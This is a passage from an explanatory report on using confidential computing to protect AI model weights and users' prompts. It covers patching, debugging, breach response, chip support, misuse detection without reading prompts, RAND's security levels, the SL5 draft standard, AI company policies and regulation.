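The approved list can become complicated too. During an update, a group of servers might have three firmware versions, two operating systems and two versions of the loader, which makes 12 possible combinations. The company can approve each combination, or approve the seven parts separately and accept that some servers might run combinations nobody has tested.

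These checks need their own infrastructure. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes a key broker that receives requests, an attestation service that checks the evidence and a third service that stores known-good measurements. The attestation service may also contact NVIDIA or Intel. If one of these services fails, servers that are already running can usually continue, but new ones can't get the model's key.

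The hospital has to maintain a similar list of the versions to which its software may send patients' notes. Apple approves versions for its users, whose devices send data only to software on its approved list. A hospital that wanted to approve every version itself would need someone available whenever the AI company issued an urgent patch.

### Keeping up with patches in 2026

The number of recorded software flaws more than doubled in 2026, so operators have many more patches to assess. Attackers exploit only a small share of these flaws, and most are in software that the hospital's service doesn't use, but operators still have to work out which ones matter.

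The best way to reduce this work is to put less software in the TEE. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend starting from an empty image and adding only what the program requires. Gloria Z lists remote login, package managers and Bluetooth drivers among the things to leave out. Suppose a full operating system needs 60 security releases a year and a minimal one needs ten. If each release takes two days to build, check and approve, the minimal system saves 100 days of work a year.

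Urgent fixes can leave no time for outside review beforehand. If attackers are already exploiting a flaw, the AI company should install the fix within hours, before an auditor can read it. The hospital then has to choose between a version with a known flaw and one that no independent reviewer has examined. It should usually accept the new version, provided the company publishes the change and someone examines it soon afterwards. A company could disguise spying code as an emergency patch, but doing so would leave a permanent record.

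The AI company can't patch everything itself, because the cloud company installs the processor's firmware. Google Cloud's release notes record that AMD reported three new firmware flaws in August 2024, one of them high-risk. A February 2025 security fix for some machines with AMD's SEV-SNP came with a warning that it might slow them down.

Gloria Z argues that customers should treat older versions as insecure as soon as a fix exists. That is correct for security, but if the cloud company takes ten days to update its machines, the AI company must either stop using them until then or accept the risk. Continuing to use them might be reasonable if the flaw requires physical access, but it would be much harder to justify if any administrator can exploit the flaw remotely.

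Lugani and Narjala (2026), in *Verifiable, private AI*, announced that Google Cloud can now move some running confidential virtual machines to other hardware during planned maintenance without exposing their memory. This makes maintenance less disruptive, but it works on a type of machine without GPUs, so it helps the supporting services more than the model.

### Finding faults without looking inside

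When an ordinary server gives strange answers, an engineer can log in, read its memory and follow a request through the program. Engineers can do none of this on Google's Private AI Compute, whose servers have no remote command line. Google says staff can't reach user data even through the emergency access that engineers often keep for serious failures.

Crash reports are a particular problem because they usually contain a copy of the program's memory, which might include a patient's notes. Google removes as much user data as possible from them, and anyone who wants to read one needs a second person's approval. Even with that approval, the report may lack the detail engineers need. Google Cloud's *Supported configurations* lists confidential machines that don't support kdump, a standard tool for saving memory after an operating system crash, so engineers have to use text logs instead.

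The GPU is even harder to examine. When Asad and Grunseid ran NVIDIA's Nsight profiler in confidential mode, GPU tracing was automatically disabled to avoid leaking protected memory. CUDA's ordinary timers became unreliable and sometimes gave negative durations. They could still record the commands that the main processor sent to the GPU, but they had to put the GPU in debug mode to time individual commands. Debug mode slowed the GPU down and would be unsuitable for real patients' notes.

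A GPU can also be slow just because of what ran on it before. One early test showed a 16% slowdown for a workload whose true slowdown was 2%, and getting a clean measurement required restarting the machine. An engineer who can't see inside the GPU might spend days looking for a software fault when a restart would fix the problem.

Instead, engineers usually try to reproduce the problem on an unprotected machine with invented notes. This works for many ordinary bugs, but not for faults that occur only in confidential mode or only with a rare combination of words in a real patient's file. The hospital may then have to remove identifying details from the file and send it to the engineers.

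Engineers can make this easier by deciding in advance which facts the program will report, such as the length of a queue or the number of failed requests. If they later need another fact, they have to change the program, which then needs a new measurement and another approval. Google collects some of its usage statistics with software that adds noise and releases only totals. Such totals can show that one request in 50 is failing, but not which hospitals sent the failed requests.

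### Breaches, keys and departing staff

To learn what an intruder did on an ordinary server, investigators can copy its memory before shutting it down. With a TEE, the host can't make a readable copy, and a restart destroys the memory key. Apple's service on Google Cloud regularly restarts the software that handles users' requests. This limits how long an intruder can stay in that software but probably also erases some evidence.

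The company then has to change any key the intruder might have obtained. With the two-key arrangement described earlier, changing only the KMS's key is quick, because the KMS only has to re-encrypt the small weights key. If the weights key may have leaked, the company has to re-encrypt the whole model and destroy the old encrypted copies, which the leaked key can still open. Re-encrypting Kimi K3's 1.56 terabytes takes 26 minutes per copy at one gigabyte a second. If the weights must stay inside a TEE, the re-encryption program needs its own build, review and approval.

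Neither approach can recover a model from a thief who has both the encrypted weights and the key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore advise against protecting too many copies with one key. Ciphers can also safely encrypt only a limited amount of data with one key, and a company with several large models could reach that limit.

If an attacker has stolen a chip's attestation key, the company needs to know which machine the chip is in. Apple keeps a permanent ledger of all the Google Cloud hardware in its service. For components that could leak user data, Apple also bases its attestations on evidence from at least two independent manufacturers, so one stolen key shouldn't be enough to fake an attestation. Few smaller companies could negotiate this with a cloud provider.

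When an engineer leaves, the company closes their accounts and replaces any passwords or keys they shared with colleagues or put into programs. A TEE makes some departures less worrying, because an engineer who could never read prompts or weights can't take any away. It matters more when someone who can approve new programs leaves. If releases need two approvals from a group of three, and one person leaves while another is on holiday, nobody can issue an urgent patch. The company needs enough approvers to cover absences, but each extra one is another person an attacker could bribe.

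### Which chips support it?

Perimeter controls mostly carry over to new hardware, because the same accounts and network rules apply whichever chip is used. With confidential computing, the choice of chip can determine whether the service is possible.

| Accelerator | Support for confidential computing |
|---|---|
| NVIDIA Hopper and Blackwell | Built into the GPU and available to rent |
| NVIDIA Vera Rubin | Built in; Google Cloud has announced machines |
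| Google TPU 8tx | Announced in November 2026 but not yet available |
| Earlier Google TPUs | No on-chip memory encryption documented in early 2026; Google's own service uses a hardened platform |
| AMD Instinct | Through the main processor's TEE, as of early 2026 |
| AWS Trainium and Inferentia | No on-chip memory encryption documented in early 2026 |

According to Jang, a Google representative confirmed at an October 2025 workshop that TPUs didn't yet support confidential computing. But on November 9, 2026, Vahdat's *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max* presented a TPU for secure and confidential inference, and Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* lists the 8tx as "Coming soon".

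The 8tx uses AMD EPYC main processors instead of the Arm ones in its sister systems, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google adds two new specialized chips for AI agents and security*. This probably lets Google use SEV-SNP, as it already does in Private AI Compute. If Google does use it, the 8tx would also have SEV-SNP's weaknesses, including its vulnerability to the attacks on memory modules.

Jang describes a way to connect AMD's Instinct GPUs to a protected virtual machine over an encrypted link. These GPUs have no trusted execution environment of their own, so their security depends on the processor and the link. AWS can check that a server is running trusted software before the weights are decrypted, but its Nitro Enclaves have historically covered only the main processor.

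Hardware support doesn't guarantee that a company can rent what it needs. Google Cloud's list of supported configurations excludes clusters of confidential GPU machines, so its standard service can't run a model too large for one machine. According to Google Cloud's *Create a Confidential VM instance with GPU*, customers can rent H100s only as "spot" machines, which Google can take back at short notice, or "flex-start" machines, which start when capacity is free. Neither is ideal for a hospital that needs summaries all day. Google also rents confidential machines with RTX Pro 6000 GPUs on ordinary or reserved terms, which suit the hospital better. *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026) describes a much more elaborate arrangement for Apple that includes specially written open-source software for the host.

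Mixed hardware makes weights harder to protect than prompts. Jang notes that Anthropic uses Trainium, TPUs and NVIDIA GPUs. Suppose 40% of an AI company's chips support confidential computing. The company can protect the hospital's notes fully by sending them all to those chips. But if the same model also runs on the other 60%, a thief can steal the weights from there. To protect the weights, the company would have to keep its most valuable model off every unsupported chip, which may be impractical when computing power is scarce.

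### Checking for misuse without reading prompts

An AI company normally looks for people who use its model to write malware or plan a poisoning. Automated systems flag suspicious conversations, and employees read some of them. If the company can't read prompts, the automated systems have to do more of this work without human review.

The program can run inside the TEE, where it can read the prompt and the answer in plaintext and refuse a dangerous request without reporting it to anyone. Private AI Compute works partly this way. Anderson and colleagues explain that after the model answers, a separate group of servers running in TEEs checks the answer against Google's policies and looks for copyrighted text. Google also separates users' identities from their requests, so its operators would struggle to link repeated attempts to one person.

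Blocking single requests doesn't stop someone who keeps trying different wordings. To suspend that person's account, the company needs some information to leave the TEE. Providers have made different choices about how much:

| Service | Who or what checks for misuse | What people can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Google Private AI Compute | Filters inside TEEs | Google sees only anonymous statistics |
| OpenAI Private Safety Processing (preview) | A program that reads past conversations | OpenAI sees an alert's category and severity |
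| Anthropic Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | Anthropic's automated systems | The customer's own staff receive warnings |
| Anthropic's 30-day retention | Automated systems, then approved reviewers | Reviewers can read flagged conversations |

Anthropic's two arrangements are perimeter controls because they limit which people may read prompts. They don't hide prompts from the machines' operators the way a TEE does.

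Without human review, false alarms become a serious problem. Suppose one request in 100,000 is dangerous, and the program catches 90% of those while wrongly flagging one harmless request in 1,000. Out of ten million requests, it catches 90 dangerous ones and flags about 10,000 harmless ones, so more than 99% of the alerts are wrong. An employee could identify the real ones by reading the conversations, but not if the company sees only a category and a severity for each alert.

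It could wait for several alerts before acting. If an honest user sends 100 requests and each has an independent one-in-1,000 chance of a false alarm, the chance of three or more alerts is

$$\binom{100}{3}(0.001)^3(0.999)^{97} + \dots \approx 0.00015$$

or about one in 6,700. But a hospital's false alarms aren't independent. A toxicology department writes about poisons every day, and a program that misunderstands one of its reports will probably misunderstand the next. The hospital should agree with the AI company in advance on how to handle such alerts.

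Alternatively, Gloria Z suggests having the first program send flagged conversations to a second private system that makes the decision. The second system can examine each conversation more carefully because it receives far fewer. But it needs its own audit and attestation, and its decision becomes visible if the company closes an account.

Privacy advocates can object that any report weakens the promise that nobody outside learns what is in a prompt. Even one yes-or-no flag can reveal a lot if the company, or a government giving it orders, can change the rule behind it. For example, a rule for detecting poisons could be changed to detect HIV. If the system keeps past conversations, ten different yes-or-no rules applied to the same note could distinguish up to $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ diagnoses.

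The company can reduce this danger by making the rule part of the measured software, so that changing it produces a new measurement that everyone can see. It can also cap the number of alerts per customer. Publishing the rule helps people evade it, but if the company keeps it secret, the hospital can't check what it looks for. An independent auditor could inspect the secret rule and vouch for its measurement, but this adds another party to trust.

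The objection is strong against a channel whose rules the company can change in secret, but much weaker against a fixed, audited rule that reports a few categories. For our hospital, the best arrangement is probably to send the alerts to its own security staff, who are already allowed to see the notes and can tell a toxicology report from a plan to poison someone. That wouldn't work for an anonymous member of the public, who has no employer to receive the warning, or for an organisation whose own managers are misusing the model.

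## What do security frameworks and regulators ask for?

Few security frameworks or laws mention confidential computing, and those that do usually allow alternatives. The frameworks written for AI focus on model weights. Rules about patients' or bank customers' data are more general and mostly let whoever holds the data choose how to protect it.

### RAND's five levels

Terms such as "SL4" come from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a RAND report (2024) based largely on interviews with 32 experts from government, AI companies and the security industry. It lists 38 ways to steal weights, from cracking a password to seizing the building by military force, and attackers have used most of them against real targets.

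RAND divides attackers into five classes by their resources and skill, and the experts estimated how well each class could carry out each attack on an ordinary technology company. They gave bribery, for example, a 60 to 80% chance of helping a crime syndicate towards the weights, and more than 80% for the most capable states. Each class has a matching security level:

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it adds |
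|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor login, basic encryption of weights |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | Keys in a KMS, outside security tests |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, corporate spies and insiders | Software that stops even authorised users from copying weights |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Confidential computing, hardware limits on outgoing data |
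| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Fully isolated networks or sealed devices |

Almost everything up to SL3 is a perimeter control. At SL3, for example, only 20 people should be able to make copies of the weights. The higher levels keep all these controls and add more.

RAND also asks for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. A layer counts only if it would hold after all the others had failed. By that test, the three controls in the earlier example count as one layer, because one stolen account could defeat them all.

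### The conditions for SL4 and SL5

RAND first asks for confidential computing at SL4, and sets three conditions:

1. The TEE resists physical attacks.
2. The key that encrypts the weights is created inside the TEE and stored nowhere else.
3. The TEE runs only signed code that someone has audited, and this code outputs only the model's answers.

The interposer attacks described earlier show that current server processors fail the first condition. A company can meet the other two, although keeping the only key inside a TEE is awkward and audits are expensive. RAND labels the whole measure "when available", so a company could argue that it has reached SL4 without implementing the measure.

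The experts disagreed about much of what SL4 and SL5 require, but overwhelmingly supported confidential computing as the next step. They debated limits on outgoing data heatedly, with some calling them very useful and others ineffective and harmful to legitimate use. For SL4, RAND suggests that the hardware should let out no more than about 5% of the weights' size per year. For a one-terabyte model, that is 50 gigabytes a year, or about 1,600 bytes a second, which can serve about eight users at once if each receives 50 four-byte tokens a second.

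A company could serve more people by running many separate installations, each with its own copy of the model and its own limit. But a thief who broke into 20 of them could collect the whole model in a year by taking a different 5% from each. RAND acknowledges that the threshold needs more research, and as written it looks unworkable for a popular public service.

At SL5, a company can keep the weights on a network with no outside connections, or in a new kind of sealed device. The device would run the model and allow limited further training, but its hardware would make it impossible to read the weights out. RAND knew of no such device in 2024 and judged SL5 unachievable at the time. RAND also wanted the device's case to meet "Security Level 6" of FIPS 140-3, a US standard for cryptographic hardware, but this is probably a mistake because the standard has only four levels.

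### Work towards SL5

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025, wants AI companies to be ready by 2028 or 2029 to reach SL5 within six months of deciding to do so. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is the group's first draft standard. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues plan for an attack equivalent to the work of 1,000 experts for years with up to $1 billion. The draft concentrates on measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips.

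Their design has an isolated network containing "weight enclaves", the only places where machines can use the weights. Each enclave must be in a single building, and hardware limits how much data can leave it. Larger amounts have to travel on encrypted disks. This could rule out training one model across several sites, because the sites need to exchange large gradients constantly. Thiergart and colleagues speculate that some training could work with daily disk deliveries.

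They also want the AI chip to protect itself, even from its own server. NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs fall short because they rely on the main processor's TEE to isolate memory and check code. Another gap is that an attacker might combine approved operations to leak the weights. For example, one operation might copy a weight matrix into the area reserved for results, and another might send out whatever is in that area. Both operations have legitimate uses. A company could prevent this by merging operations into larger programs and verifying that no combination of these programs can leak the weights, though that would make its software more complicated.

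The hospital couldn't use a model on this network because the draft prohibits all external connections. Thiergart and colleagues have a different customer in mind, an AI company whose models do most of its research and are worth more used internally than sold.

Companies may not be able to reach SL5 alone. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private background checks are good enough and suggest that governments may have to help. Nevo, who also worked on the RAND report, proposes a national programme in the US in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*. Nevo argues that AI models will increasingly help attackers with fewer resources too.

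### What AI companies promise

Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the SL5 draft, but that doesn't commit their companies to it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" for models that could replace the rare experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons, or that could automate AI research or dramatically speed it up.

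These are recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it can't commit to following them on its own. For the weapons models, it promises at least its existing ASL-3 protections. For models that automate research, it promises ambitious security research and much more thorough internal monitoring, but doesn't commit to a RAND security level.

Anthropic's earlier policy committed it to pause if it couldn't put the required protections in place in time. According to GovAI, Anthropic now argues that some of those commitments make sense only if other companies match them, because it could otherwise fall behind. It still promises to delay if it is clearly ahead with such a model and lacks a strong argument that the risk is contained. This promise constrains Anthropic, but only until a competitor catches up.

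The protections listed for these thresholds don't include confidential computing, except indirectly as part of SL4. Anthropic's research projects touch on related problems. By October 2026, Anthropic had a prototype that checks whether answers came from a particular set of weights, which protects integrity but not secrecy. Its prototypes of isolated networks didn't focus on physical security, which both RAND and the SL5 draft treat as essential.

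Other companies have been no more specific. The 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* recommended RAND's security levels SL2 to SL4, depending on what a model can do. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of the same year used the company's own security standard instead.

### Do a cloud company's staff count as insiders?

The blog post *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* (November 2025) argued that weights are no more secure than the cloud companies that host them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) promised to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights", and listed corporate espionage teams among those attackers. Amazon, Google and Microsoft run machines that hold Claude's weights. If an executive at one of them ordered a theft, a team could walk up to a server and copy the weights from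 its memory. The post didn't consider this likely, but argued that Anthropic had promised to withstand it and probably couldn't.

A member of Anthropic's staff replied that the policy excluded this threat. On that reading, people at a cloud company who have access to the machines are insiders, and the policy didn't cover sophisticated insiders. People with authorised access are hard to defend against for similar reasons, whoever employs them. The staff member added that ASL-3 was mainly meant to keep the weights from individuals and small terrorist groups, and that a theft by Amazon would add little to that danger.

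The critic objected that the policy speaks of "internal employees", which most readers would take to mean Anthropic's own. The critic had expected the exclusion to cover 50 to 100 people, and estimated that Anthropic's reading extended it to 2,000 or 3,000. Others defended Anthropic on different grounds, arguing that a cloud company caught stealing from a customer would face criminal charges and enormous commercial damage, and that these companies already guard classified government data. They also complained that the critic hadn't identified any particular control that would fail.

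The critic has the better argument about the wording, and Anthropic's representative agreed to press for a clearer text. Anthropic's argument about terrorists is reasonable, but it offers little reassurance to anyone worried about a competitor stealing the model, since Amazon and Google build their own models. The defenders rely on guards, contracts and the fear of prison. These perimeter controls may well be enough, but they don't make theft technically difficult in the way that a TEE meeting RAND's first condition would.

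The 2026 policy asks for less, which makes the original question less pressing. For models at the ASL-3 level, it recommends precautions against "opportunistic theft", which is unlikely to include planned theft by a cloud company. Even where it recommends SL4, it says that companies bound by the same safety rules needn't treat one another as threats.

### Laws and official guidance

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to provide adequate cybersecurity for the weights, and a voluntary code of practice from July 2025 describes how they can show that they comply. In the US, California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they secure unreleased weights. Security agencies in the US, the UK and allied countries issued joint guidance in 2024, *Deploying AI Systems Securely*.

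NIST's catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, covers all kinds of computer systems. In the US, HIPAA's Security Rule covers health data, and European financial companies must follow the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA).

| Rule or guidance | Technique or outcome? | Is it binding? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Outcome: adequate protection for the model and its infrastructure | Yes |
| EU code of practice | Both: gives confidential computing as an example of how to protect weights in use | Only on companies that sign, which may use alternatives |
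| California SB 53 | Neither: the company describes its own practices | Yes |
| NIST SP 800-53 | Mostly outcomes | On US federal agencies, not on AI companies in general |
| *Deploying AI Systems Securely* | Some techniques, such as storing weights in a hardware security module | No |
| HIPAA Security Rule | Encryption, or a documented alternative where encryption isn't reasonable | Yes |
| DORA's technical standards | Encryption, including of data in use where necessary | Yes |

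DORA's standards come closest to requiring redesigned computation for customers' data. But a bank that can't encrypt data in use may instead process it in a separate, protected environment or take equivalent measures, so a well-guarded ordinary server might qualify.

HIPAA doesn't require a TEE, so our hospital could comply while using an ordinary service whose cloud administrators can read the notes.

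One control in SP 800-53 specifies little beyond an outcome, which is to "prevent the exfiltration of information", and lets the organisation choose how often to test this. Thiergart and colleagues turn the same control into a limit that an inspector could measure, by using hardware to restrict the data leaving the enclave that holds the model's weights.

Anthropic (2026) has proposed a law that would count the theft of a powerful model's weights as a "critical safety incident". This definition does not prescribe how to prevent theft. But a company has to notice a theft before anyone can count it, and RAND warns that most advanced intruders go undetected for years.

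### Exporting models and chips

The choice of technique is more urgent for exported models, because the building's owner may be the attacker. RAND warns that protecting weights is much harder in countries whose intelligence services use state power against organisations operating there. At SL5, RAND expects even a model running on a customer's premises to stay inside one of the sealed devices.

Governments could apply the same idea to exports by making attested hardware a condition of a licence. With today's hardware, this probably wouldn't stop a government that could send technicians into the building. For a model that such a government badly wants, the safer policy for now is to keep the weights at home and let foreign customers send their requests there. Those customers would have to trust a foreign company with their data.

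The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, would require exported AI chips to have a way of verifying their location. That could expose smuggling, but it wouldn't protect the model weights on a chip that is in its authorized location.

### Should rules name a technique?

One argument for naming confidential computing in rules is that hardware changes slowly. Thiergart and colleagues note that chip makers take years to develop security features, and that customers who wait for a finished design can't influence it. A legal requirement would give manufacturers a reason to start now. It would also be easier to enforce, because an inspector can check an attestation more easily than they can judge whether security is "adequate".

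Companies could buy a product that is labeled a TEE but lacks the security properties they need. For example, RAND's later guidance, *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*, lists AMD's SEV and Intel's SGX and TDX among its off-the-shelf solutions, and repeats a vendor's claim that hardware enclaves are "tamper-proof against physical access". Researchers have since broken all three product families with cheap equipment. Any of them would still satisfy a law that simply required a TEE, and such a law might discourage companies from adopting something better that it didn't mention.

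Naming only an outcome avoids that problem, but lets each company decide whether it has succeeded. The EU code sensibly compromises by naming a technique and allowing equivalents, though someone still has to judge what is equivalent. RAND's three conditions suggest a stricter version. A rule could require that someone with full control of the server and an hour alone with it be unable to extract the weights, and that an independent team test this. Today's TEEs would probably fail that test, so a regulator would have to set a deadline for passing it and rely on guarded buildings until then.
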